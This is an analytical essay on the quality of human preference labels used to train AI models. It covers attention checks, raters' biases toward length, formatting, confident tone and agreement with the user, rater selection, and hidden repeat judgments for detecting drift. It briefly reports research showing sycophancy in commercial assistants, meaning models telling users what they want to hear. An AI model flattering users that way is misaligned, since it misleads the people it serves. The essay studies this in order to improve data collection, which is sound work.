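Passing the check barely changes the estimated chance that a veteran is reading carefully, and half of the veterans who fail were reading carefully. If the collector removes everyone who fails, nearly all the remaining newcomers will be careful readers, but about one in six of the remaining veterans will be careless. These figures are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured how often careless raters recognise a check.

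Checks are still useful. According to the summary of the nine-sample study, two simple checks at the start raised average response validity from 0.771 to 0.822, with the largest gains in the weakest samples. They also did little harm to how well the samples represented the population. Checks seem good at removing people who aren't reading at all, but passing them doesn't prove that a veteran reads carefully.

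Frequent checks may also change how people read. The psychologists who compared workers with students point out that workers who expect trick questions may search ordinary questions for traps. In preference work, such a rater might give too much weight to a trivial slip because it looks planted. This error would come from experience and effort together, and more checks could make it worse.

A better check would use the ordinary task. After some choices, the collector could ask the rater what the two responses disagreed about. Someone who had read both could answer easily, and the question would have no fixed format for raters to recognise in advance. Raters can now ask a chatbot to write the answer, so a choice among several specific differences may work better.

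### Careful work with a bad rule

Attention checks and time limits can miss habituated raters, because a rater can apply a learned shortcut carefully. For example, a rater might spend a year on a project that penalised any response without a source, then move to one whose instructions prefer short answers to simple questions. A user asks how many kilometres are in five miles. Response A is "about 8". Response B gives the same number, a link to a conversion table and a paragraph on the history of the mile. The rater could read both responses carefully and still choose B because it has a source.

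An experienced rater spends four minutes reading both responses, opening the link and confirming that it supports the answer, then chooses B. They would pass almost any attention check and could explain what each response said, but they have followed a rule from an old project instead of the new instructions. A newcomer who chose B after ten seconds because it was on the left would have produced the same label.

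Krosnick's three conditions suggest a way to tell these cases apart. Low effort should become less common when the task gets easier, but a firmly held rule should have little effect on how carefully someone reads, and raters should keep following it when the task changes. A collector could randomly assign raters to judge either long or short versions of probe pairs, keeping the decisive difference between the responses the same in both versions. If the suspected shortcut is to choose the longer response, one response should still be clearly longer in the short version.

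Suppose newcomers choose wrongly on 40% of the long probe pairs but only 15% of the short ones, while veterans choose wrongly on 40% of both. The newcomers probably didn't want to read so much text. A learned rule could plausibly explain the veterans' errors, which don't vary with length. Misunderstanding the instructions could produce the same pattern, so the collector should also ask a few of these veterans to explain their choices.

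Higher pay would be a less reliable test. Saravanos and colleagues review several earlier experiments on Mechanical Turk, most of which found that pay made little difference to the quality of answers. In one, researchers offered 2, 10 or 50 cents for a five-minute task and got similar data at every rate, although low pay slowed recruitment. At least one experiment found better work at higher rates. So if a bonus doesn't change a rater's choices, the rater might be choosing out of habit, or the bonus might not have increased their effort.

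The two faults can also occur together. Shortcuts save time, so a tired or bored rater has an extra reason to use one, but may still read properly when a pair is short or interesting. Such a rater would make fewer errors on the short probe pairs but would still make some out of habit. Easier tasks and shorter sessions might improve effort, but correcting the habit would require clearer instructions and examples in which the old rule gives the wrong answer.

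Removing careless raters without checking for shared habits can make those habits more influential. Suppose a project has 100 raters who each supply the same number of labels. Twenty carelessly choose at random, 20 carefully apply an outdated rule, and 60 judge well. Removing the careless raters reduces noise, but it raises the share of labels from raters who use the outdated rule from 20% to 25%.

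## Finding the shortcuts raters use to compare AI responses

To find raters who use shortcuts, a collector has to know which shortcuts to look for. Studies of human preferences suggest four: choosing the response that is longer, has more formatting, sounds more confident or agrees with the user. Unlike the survey research, most of these studies measured judgments of AI responses directly. They show what raters favour, but not whether raters learned to favour it on the job. Each feature can also be a good reason to choose a response.

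### Length

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that Singhal and colleagues (2024) found longer responses to be more common among the preferred responses in preference datasets than among the rejected ones. This correlation can't show whether raters liked the length itself or the information that came with it.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tried to separate length from quality. They asked 51 practising lawyers to compare pieces of legal work that an AI model had produced at three levels of quality. The lawyers preferred the higher-quality output in 66.9% of comparisons, but the higher-quality output was also the longer one in 99.3% of them. The researchers therefore took 300 of these comparisons, kept the best output in each, and replaced the weaker one with a new version longer than the best. For example, if the best output had 1,400 words and the weaker one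 1,000, the new version would have about 1,800. Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge the new pairs, and the share of comparisons in which they chose the best output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

A simple model divides the best output's advantage into a part that goes with length, $L$, and a part that doesn't, $Q$. Reversing which output is longer changes the sign of $L$:

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

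This gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. If the outputs were equal in length, the best one would win 57% of comparisons, losing about two-thirds of its original advantage. The estimate is rough because it depends on 12 people. The share of the advantage unrelated to length could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

The model also assumes that only length changed. But a language model made to write 1,800 words instead of 1,000 may add useful analysis, and Yang and colleagues point out that thorough legal work is often long for good reason. The lawyers had also seen the best output before. If some remembered their earlier choice and stuck to it, the true effect would be larger.

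Few of the lawyers can have always chosen the longer output. Doing so would have meant choosing the higher-level output in almost all of the original comparisons, but the lawyers chose it in two-thirds of them. How much the lengths differed also mattered little. The lawyers preferred the higher-level output in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% of those with the largest.

Another experiment found that raters disliked extra length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses so that one feature became stronger while the others stayed as similar as possible. Three Prolific raters judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided the result. When the rewrite made a response longer without adding substance, raters preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs.

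The two results are compatible if raters value what longer responses usually contain. A longer legal memo may cover a point that the shorter one missed, whereas padding adds nothing useful. The working conditions also differed. Bharadwaj and colleagues allowed each person at most three judgments per study and rejected submissions without a careful written justification. Raters who compare responses all day without having to explain their choices could well rely more on length, but neither study tested this.

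Length is an easy shortcut because raters can see it without reading a response to the end. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) followed how raters read and found that they tended to skip the later parts of responses, especially the one they rejected. This can be a sensible way to save time when a response is clearly worse, but raters may miss a serious error in the last paragraph. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, warns that some users may not read both responses carefully and may judge them by length, tone or formatting.

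Removing the influence of length altogether would be a mistake. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work on two methods for making reward models less sensitive to length. Both lowered the models' overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters preferred the longer response.

### Formatting and technical language

Raters in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues responded very differently to the other features. The table shows how often the majority preferred the version with more of each feature, and how often all three raters made the same choice. It excludes ties and three-way splits. The last column shows, for 2,500 pairs from an existing preference dataset, how often the response with the feature was preferred when only one response had it.

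| Feature | Preferred in rewritten pairs | All three raters agreed | Preferred in existing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists and other structure | About 90% | 42% | 65.5% |
| Agreement with the user | About 50% | 22% | Not reported |
| Extra length | 33.7% | 16% | Not reported |
| Technical language | 20.9% | 32% | 54.4% |

Structure was the only feature that raters clearly favoured, and they also agreed about it most often, so favouring it may well be a shared habit. But preferring a list is often reasonable. Someone who asks how to bake bread will probably find numbered steps easier to follow than a paragraph, even if both contain the same information. The preference becomes a shortcut when raters choose a list that contains a serious error, or choose one for a user who asked for a letter of condolence.

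Existing datasets can mislead collectors about how raters respond to technical language. Raters preferred the response with more jargon slightly more than half the time in the existing data, but only about a fifth of the time when responses were rewritten to change little besides the jargon. In the existing data, raters may have been choosing those responses for other reasons, since responses with more technical terms may also be more precise or better informed. A collector who saw only that data might conclude that jargon easily impresses raters.

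### Confidence

In the main experiment on confident tone, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*) told language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the raters. One group of Prolific raters scored the overall quality of each response from 1 to 5, a second marked its errors, and a third judged how assertive and complex it was. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68.

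The correlation between confidence and quality scores doesn't show that confidence raised the scores, since better answers may also sound more confident. Telling the models to be cautious also raised their refusal rate from 3.5% under ordinary instructions to 24%. Refusals lowered quality scores more than any other fault did, so they may account for some of the correlation.

The error marks provide better evidence of a shortcut. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error and compared their results with the raters'. Raters missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive responses. They also thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. Tone therefore misled the raters. However, the researchers knew what they were testing,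 so their checks were not fully independent.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a response with one written for a different prompt, and raters gave the misplaced response the lower score more than 97% of the time. They were paying attention, but checking a fact takes much more work than noticing that a response is off topic.

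Complex language was also associated with higher scores, with a correlation of 0.53. Raters were partly justified in favoring it, because the researchers found fewer factual errors in complex responses. The raters in the 2025 experiment, who mostly rejected added jargon, were comparing two versions of the same content, so technical language was no sign of accuracy. A collector could test the effect of confidence in the same way, by writing one answer in both a confident and a hesitant tone. Raters are sometimes right to prefer confidence, since a response that hedges about whether Paris is the capital of France is worse than one that simply says so.

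### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues showed it in several commercial assistants, then looked for a cause in existing preference data. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), they found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. *Reward Bias Substitution* adds that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people preferred.

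A newer experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues found that raters did not prefer more agreeable responses. The experiment used 100 prompts that expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and a language model made one version of each response more agreeable. Raters chose that version about half the time. But the rewriting mainly added validation and echoed the user's wording. A rater indifferent to flattery might still prefer a response that wrongly confirms something they believe.

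The raters were also judging replies to someone else's opinion. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) predicts that if people reward agreement because they like having their views confirmed, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. Anthropic's raters for the helpful-and-harmless data held the conversations themselves, while OpenAI's current contractors read prompts from real users. A collector could test the prediction by having the person who wrote the prompt and a second rater judge the same pair of responses.

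A pair of responses can reveal that raters use agreement with the user as a shortcut only if the user's belief is clearly false, because agreeing is the right response when the user is right. The response that corrects the user must also be otherwise as polite and complete as the one that agrees.

### How a project can teach a rule

Raters may bring some of these preferences with them, but a project can strengthen them or create new ones, including through the worked examples in its instructions. Parmar and colleagues argued in 2022 that crowdworkers pick up patterns from such examples and repeat them in the data they produce. Their evidence came from people writing test items for language models, so extending it to preference ratings is an inference.

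Raters can learn shortcuts from the examples they are given. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes a 2019 OpenAI project in which researchers explained the task to raters partly through about 100 comparisons the researchers had made. Suppose the longer response wins in 80 out of 100 examples because the researchers like thorough answers. Even if the instructions don't mention length, a rater can easily learn that the longer response is usually the right choice. If the collector includes as many examples where the shorter response wins, raters will have to look for the real reason one response is better.

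Written guidelines for each item leave less room for such guesses, and raters who have to look something up can't rely entirely on tone. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project, raters received criteria specific to each prompt, had to check facts with a search engine, and had a language model run code to see whether it worked.

Selecting raters by agreement is a second way to teach them a rule. When OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, it generally turned away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that this suited OpenAI's stated aim of training the model on the researchers' own preferences. For its helpful-and-harmless data, Anthropic instead let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. It did not filter them by agreement, though it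 banned a few whose work was very poor. The company hoped that more varied data would be about as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

An agreement test doesn't show why a rater agrees. The lawyers' comparisons are an extreme example. If Yang and colleagues had treated the intended quality levels as the right answers and required 75% agreement, a rater who only counted words would have passed with 99.3%, while the average lawyer would have failed with 66.9%. OpenAI's applicants were tested on different material, and nothing suggests that they passed by counting words. But when the expected answer is usually the longer one, agreement tests favour raters who choose by length, and repeating the tests throughout a project gives other raters a reason to start doing the same.

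Anthropic's choice avoids that pressure but does nothing about shortcuts that raters already use. Its raters also had some guidance, since the company ran a Slack channel for discussing difficult cases. Neither company appears to have published a comparison of how much its raters relied on length or tone under different selection rules.

A sound principle can also become a crude rule as feedback passes from one person to another. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes a project in which researchers spoke directly to seven internal raters by message and video call. For 40 external raters, they sent feedback in batches to an intermediary, who decided how to pass it on. Hypothetically, a comment such as "this answer leaves out the dosage" could reach the external raters as "prefer more detailed answers", and they would all learn the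 same rule at once. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes a similar point about shared working conditions, which can shift many raters in the same direction. Checking whether raters agree with one another would not reveal a bias they share.

Payment per item rewards any shortcut that saves time. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 for each submission, based on four minutes of work at $15 an hour. Someone who decided in one minute would have earned $60 an hour. Their limit of three judgments kept the possible gain small, but it could be large on a project with thousands of comparisons. Raters then learn from rejections and feedback which shortcuts go unpenalized. Hourly pay removes this incentive, unless the project also sets a target for speed. No experiment seems to have compared how the two forms of payment affect the use of shortcuts.

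### Experts and ordinary raters

If ordinary raters rely on shortcuts because they can't judge the content, subject experts should make different choices. In MultiPref, two ordinary raters and two screened experts judged each of the 10,461 pairs. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the two groups often disagreed about individual pairs but ranked the six AI models in the same order.

Two groups can disagree on many individual pairs and still rank the models the same way. Suppose each group compares models X and Y on the same 100 prompts and prefers X on 60 of them, but their choices are otherwise unrelated. They would agree on only about 52 prompts, yet both would rank X above Y. A ranking of six models also has few positions that could change. A stable ranking is useful to someone who only needs to know which model is best, but a reward model learns from the individual pairs, so the disagreements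 affect it. The comparison doesn't show that either group was using a shortcut. *Diverging Preferences* released the individual labels for MultiPref so that researchers could study why people disagree.

Few datasets allow researchers to repeat this comparison. *Whose Gold?* also considered PRISM, which has only one person per conversation, and the standard release of HelpSteer2, which doesn't include information on who gave each score.

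*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about how experts and ordinary raters differ. Three communication experts and a larger number of crowdworkers rated 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to offer emotional support. Both groups answered the same questions, such as how far the helper had acknowledged the other person's feelings. They gave ratings on scales rather than choosing between two responses.

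The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Across 21 measures, the median was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between experts and crowdworkers. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the second figure, but the results for the individual measures support 0.33.) Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 measures. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers may have given helpers credit for good intentions instead of judging what the helpers wrote. This would be a kind of shortcut, though probably one people bring from everyday life.

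Training did not remove the difference between crowdworkers and experts. In one of the four datasets, the crowdworkers had received an hour of training. On the fairly simple question of whether the helper had tried to explore the other person's experiences, their agreement with the experts was still only 0.51, while agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.74 to 0.84.

On six measures, researchers also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. Crowdworkers agreed with those ratings more closely (0.33) than experts did (0.11), so the experts weren't necessarily better judges of what helped. Kumar and colleagues point out that the crowdworkers and the people seeking support may both have rated generously. But if a developer wants responses that users find comforting, agreement with experts may be the wrong standard.

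Neither comparison tests for habituation, because expertise in a subject is different from experience with rating. A nurse on their first day of rating has less rating experience than someone with no medical training who has judged 5,000 responses about medicine. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* had between 3 and 35 years of legal experience, but this doesn't show how long they had been rating AI responses. Yang and colleagues broke down some results by years of practice, but only to compare two methods of judging, not to see whether senior lawyers relied more on length.

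### A regression to test the effect of tenure

No published study appears to have tested whether raters rely more on length, formatting, confidence or agreement as they gain experience. There are good reasons to suspect they might. Raters respond to some of these features, projects reward following certain rules, and experienced survey participants sometimes answer from memory.

A company with dated records of its raters' work could test it with a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors affect the chance of a choice. For length, the basic version is

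$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \beta_1\,\Delta q + \beta_2\,\Delta \ell + \beta_3\,(\Delta \ell \times T)$$

Here $\Delta q$ is the difference in quality between A and B, and $\Delta \ell$ is the difference in length, counted in doublings, so it equals 1 when A is twice as long as B. $T$ is tenure, measured as the base-10 logarithm of one plus the number of comparisons the rater has already done. It is 0 for a new rater and 3 after 999 comparisons. The important coefficient, $\beta_3$, measures how the influence of length changes with tenure.

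Suppose that $\beta_2$ is 0.2 and $\beta_3$ is 0.1. When two responses are equally good and one is twice as long, a new rater chooses the longer one 55% of the time. After 999 comparisons, the log-odds are 0.2 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5, so the rater chooses the longer one 62% of the time. If $\beta_3$ were zero, the rate would stay at 55%.

A positive $\beta_3$ could also mean that raters had become more consistent. Suppose a new rater's choices give coefficients of 1.0 for quality and 0.2 for length, and an experienced rater's give 1.5 and 0.3. The experienced rater makes fewer random choices but gives length the same weight relative to quality. Distinguishing these cases requires adding a fourth term to the regression, $\Delta q \times T$, which allows the influence of quality to change with tenure as well.

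The quality scores are the hardest part. If they come from the same raters, a shared liking for length will raise the scores of longer responses and hide the effect of length on the raters' choices. They should come from careful judges outside the project who can check facts and don't know what the raters chose. Even then, experienced raters may notice useful details in longer responses that the judges missed, and this skill would look like a shortcut in the regression. Probe pairs avoid much of the problem because the collector decides in advance which response is better.

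Selection could also produce a positive $\beta_3$ if people who like long responses stay on the project. The analysis should therefore give each rater a separate starting preference for length and measure how it changes as that person does more work. Instructions and AI models also change over time, so the collector should compare experienced raters with newcomers who judged similar pairs in the same weeks. Even with these controls, a dataset with millions of labels but only eight effective raters couldn't show whether experience changes raters' preference for length.

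The same regression can test the other features. A test for formatting would replace $\Delta \ell$ with a variable that equals 1 if only A has a list, −1 if only B has one, and 0 otherwise. Including all the features at once is better, since long responses also tend to have more headings and lists. Otherwise, a growing preference for lists could look like a growing preference for length.

MultiPref comes close to having the necessary data. It also records how long each judgment took, as *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) notes. Anyone could use it to estimate whether response length influenced experts and ordinary raters differently. But it has too few labels from each rater to show the effects of months of work, and it doesn't record raters' earlier experience. Companies that employ the same raters for months are much better placed to run the test.

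## Testing whether a rater's judgments hold over time

The regression needs months of dated records and independent quality scores, which many collectors don't have. A simpler check is to show raters a pair they have already judged, without telling them, and see whether they make the same choice. These hidden repeats measure test–retest agreement and can also show whether a rater's choices are shifting in one direction. They can reveal a habit as it forms, but not one that was already established when the repeats began.

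### How to run hidden repeats

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the first showing and the repeat. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 judgments and raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250.

They also suggest at least 15–20 repeats per rater, which is too few to judge most individuals. On 20 repeats, a rater whose true agreement is 80% will usually score between 60% and 95%, while one who chooses at random will usually score between 30% and 70%. The 100 repeats per rater in their example would distinguish these raters much better.

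When a rater sees a pair for the second time, the two responses should appear in the opposite order. Otherwise, a rater who always clicks on the left will agree with themselves every time. The collector should also pick the repeated pairs at random. If they include only pairs on which the rater first chose the shorter response, every change will be toward the longer one, and ordinary inconsistency will look like a growing preference for length.

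The best gap before showing a rater the same pair again depends on the purpose of the test. After an hour, the rater may remember the pair and repeat the earlier choice, so agreement will look too high. After three months, memory matters less, but the instructions may have changed, and a rater who follows the new ones should sometimes choose differently. Using both short and long gaps helps separate day-to-day inconsistency from gradual change.

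Even a careful rater won't reach 100%. If a rater chooses response A with probability $p$ each time, independently of the earlier choice, the expected agreement is

$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The expected agreement is about 90% when $p$ is 0.95, 68% when it is 0.8, and 50% when the rater has no preference. Low agreement may therefore only mean that the two responses are close in quality, so comparisons between raters should use pairs of similar difficulty.

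High agreement between a rater's repeated judgments doesn't prove that the rater reads carefully. A rater who always chooses the longer response will score 100% on repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues give the similar example of a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and applies that reading consistently. Probe pairs can test whether consistent choices are also good ones.

| Agreement on repeats | Accuracy on probe pairs | Likely explanation |
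|---|---|---|
| High | High | Skilled, careful judgment |
| High | Low | A learned shortcut or misunderstood instructions |
| Low | Low | Guessing or low effort |
| Low | High | Careful judgment of pairs that are nearly equal |

### Random inconsistency and drift

A single agreement figure can hide a shift in a rater's judgments in one direction. Suppose two raters each judge 100 pairs of responses in their first month, and the same 100 pairs six months later. Each pair has one longer and one shorter response, and each rater repeats their original choice on 80 pairs.

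| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice both times | 80 | 80 |
| Changed from shorter to longer | 10 | 18 |
| Changed from longer to shorter | 10 | 2 |
| Chose the longer response at first | 50 | 50 |
| Chose the longer response later | 50 | 66 |

Rater 1 is somewhat inconsistent but has no more liking for length than before. Rater 2 has drifted toward longer responses by 16 percentage points. The drift is the difference between the two kinds of change, divided by the number of repeats:

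$$\text{drift} = \frac{18 - 2}{100} = 0.16$$

If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split as uneven as 18 to 2 would occur only about once in 2,500 times. With 20 repeats and the same 80% agreement, only four judgments would change. All four would go the same way by chance one time in eight, so the collector would have to pool the changes from many raters. Pooling also suits the main concern, a habit that many raters come to share.

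Drift can be an improvement. If the longer responses in these pairs were usually more accurate, Rater 2 may have learned to check facts. The collector can check this by having independent judges review the pairs on which the rater changed their mind.

### Repeat agreement on preference labels

The most direct evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people prefer chatbot responses that draw on personal information about them. Participants from Prolific compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Ten of them returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

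The formula above gives 68% if participants chose their favoured response 80% of the time on every pair. A single label would then be a fair but imperfect guide to what the person usually prefers. Some mismatches may have been milder than a reversal, because participants could answer "about the same" and the study counted a repeat as a match only if it favoured the same response.

Agreement was 73.9% for the 46 comparisons in which the participant had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% for the 29 in which they had called it "slightly better". This pattern is expected, but with so few comparisons the difference could easily be due to chance. The overall figure is also uncertain. Treating the 75 comparisons as independent gives a range of roughly 57% to 77%, and the true range is probably wider because they came from only ten people.

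The researchers then tested their reward model only on pairs with a "much better" judgment. It predicted 72.8% of these choices, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% repeat agreement. But a model might be able to exceed repeat agreement. If people choose their favourite about 85% of the time on every pair, they will agree with themselves about 74% of the time, yet a perfect model could predict 85% of their choices. A perfect model would be limited to 74% only if people were certain about some pairs and had no preference on the rest.

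### Similar prompts, different scores

Most preference datasets contain no planned repeat ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore searched two existing datasets for similar prompts that the same person had rated. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. Both datasets contain scores for single items, on a scale of about 100 points, rather than choices between two responses. The researchers called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

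By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median rate across individual raters was 36.7% in PluriHarms, close to the overall figure, but 56.4% in PRISM, almost three times the overall figure.

The median probably comes from a much larger set of pairs than the 19.9% does, although the paper doesn't state this. An appendix includes results for 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, and 54.9% of those are inconsistent. A less likely explanation is that both figures come from the same set, and a few very consistent raters supplied most of the pairs. For example, if one rater is inconsistent on 9 of 90 pairs and two others are each inconsistent on 3 of 5, the overall rate is 15% but the median is 60%.

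Neither PRISM figure measures how often people change their minds about the same response. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In the remaining 71, the responses differed, so the rater may have liked one more than the other.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the two prompts differ in ways that should affect the score. In one pair, for example, the first prompt is about how a school records grades and the second is about what personal details it keeps on its pupils. After allowing for such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues classed only 78 of the 673 cases (11.6%) as strongly inconsistent.

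In the 44 clearest cases in PRISM, a rater scored the same response to the same prompt from the same AI model more than once. One person saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real preference to report, and that in 14 the rater had formed one on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time.

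The researchers selected all 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often raters contradict themselves. The paper doesn't report how many identical items received similar scores. The explanations for the differences are also the researchers' interpretations. For example, a greeting's score might depend on which other responses the rater had just seen. Having raters compare the same two responses again would largely avoid this problem, because they would judge each response against the same alternative both times.

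Three of the PluriHarms pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and two of them show the difference between random and one-directional change. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters gave the two wordings scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores differed by only 1.1 points. In a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% did, but one wording averaged 14.9 points higher. More raters would average out the inconsistency in the software pair, but not the effect of wording in the reactor pair. The same reasoning applies to drift over time, although these pairs tested changes in wording.

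Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme compared with that rater's scores overall, without using repeated or closely matched prompts. A rater who scored every self-harm prompt 90 would count as consistent. Someone who gave a low score to a question about prevention and a high score to a request for instructions could count as inconsistent, even if they would repeat both scores exactly.

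The 18.6% is also hard to reconcile with the appendix, where the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. If the dataset has 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3%, and only the two counts together come close to 18.6%. Either way, a developer who kept only the more consistent half would get stricter data as well as less noisy data, because those raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. The paper acknowledges that whether this would improve a reward model is an open question.

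Inconsistent raters were hard to identify in advance. Age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures explained almost none of the variation. The researchers did not test tenure.

### Forgetting a choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when someone misreports their choice to them. Psychologists had earlier tested this with photographs of faces and called the failure to notice "choice blindness". Fifty people from Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. After half of their choices, Wu showed them one response on a new page, labeled as their choice, and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Four times per person, it was the response they had rejected.

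Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. In 42 cases, they justified the swapped response with details that appeared only in that response. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the "specific and accurate information" in the answer they had rejected.

This does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. The study recorded each choice before showing the swapped page, so the original label was still there and still matched what the person had clicked. Nobody swaps responses in ordinary preference collection. The experiment shows that people often have a weak memory of which response they chose, or little commitment to it, and a person can make a sensible choice and then forget it. Wu did not ask participants to judge the same pairs again, which would have shown whether the choices themselves were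 stable, and leaves that to future work. (Separate experiments in the paper corrupt training labels on purpose, but they don't estimate how many real labels are wrong.)

Some participants may also have noticed the swap without mentioning it. In 69 cases, the participant's explanation still fitted the response they had originally chosen. Nine people who had not reported any swaps at the time described them in a questionnaire at the end. Participants who need approval to be paid may be reluctant to tell a researcher that the page is wrong. The page also showed only one response, while many rating tools keep both on the screen.

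The finding suggests that veterans who are asked after choosing why they preferred a response may give an explanation they made up while rereading the response. This is another reason to have a few raters think aloud while they compare. Wu did not compare people with different amounts of experience, so the study can't show whether veterans remember their choices better or worse than beginners.

### Change during a long project

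A rater's judgments may also change gradually over a project, through fatigue, boredom or growing familiarity with the material. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. The students worked in seven batches between March and May. Their agreement with one another fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

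The researchers also looked for "autopilot", where someone repeats the same label without much thought. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and runs of five or more became more common for two of the students. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because tweets in random order would produce runs of about 1.6 on average, given how common each label was in the whole dataset. The early runs were slightly shorter than that and the late ones slightly longer, and a batch with more negative tweets would also have longer runs.

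Working faster didn't explain the fall in agreement. The students sped up from about 20 seconds a tweet to less than 9, but they worked equally fast on tweets they agreed on and tweets they didn't. The sharpest fall in agreement also came after most of the increase in speed.

Scheduling predicted agreement much better. The three students' agreement was 0.98 on tweets they all labelled within a minute of one another, but 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. They labelled later batches at more widely spread times, probably because of coursework and tests. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time share a similar state of mind. But 0.98 is high enough that the students may have sat together and discussed the tweets, although they could not see one another's labels in the software. If so, agreement in the early batches was inflated, and part of the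 later fall came from the students working more independently.

Because the students never labelled the same tweet twice, the study can't show whether any of them changed their standards. Falling agreement between them could mean that one student's standards drifted, that all three became careless, or that they stopped talking to one another. Repeating some tweets without telling the students would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

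*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), a study of academic writing, repeated sentences to check its annotators' consistency. Two of the paper's authors read 1,000 sentences containing "rather than", split into two batches, and marked the uses that annoyed them. In each batch, 40 early sentences appeared again later under new identifiers. One annotator gave the repeated sentences the same label 76% of the time and the other 84%. In another set of sentences, which they labelled later, both were consistent 80% of the time.

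Yet the two annotators seem to have moved in opposite directions. Among sentences from 2026 papers, the first annotator marked 11.5% as annoying in the original batches and 17.9% in the later set, while the second annotator's rate fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. The later set contained different sentences, but both annotators read the same ones, so the sentences alone don't easily explain why one rate rose and the other fell. The first annotator also reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. This resembles the worked example, where two raters had equal agreement but different trends, although here the evidence of drift comes from overall rates, and few of the hidden repeats changed to or from "annoying".

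Percentages like these also need a baseline. Most uses annoyed neither person, so the two annotators could often agree just by giving the common label. They agreed with each other 74% of the time in the original batches, almost as often as the first annotator matched their own earlier labels. For the rare label "annoying", however, each person was much more consistent with themselves than with the other. The same problem would arise if raters called most pairs a tie, so a collector should then calculate agreement separately for the pairs where raters preferred one response.

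Zamaraeva and colleagues also shuffled sentences from different years together, so that drift would affect them all about equally. Companies should do the same with responses when comparing two AI models. If raters judge the old model's responses in January and the new model's in June, a growing preference for longer responses could look like an improvement in the model.

### Comparing newcomers with veterans

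These studies support using hidden repeats and suggest that noticeable inconsistency is normal, but they are too small to set a standard for professional raters. Only the 68% figure measures repeated choices between AI responses, and it comes from ten people over three days. The evidence on longer projects comes from three students and two researchers who labelled other kinds of text. None of the studies compares novices with veterans.

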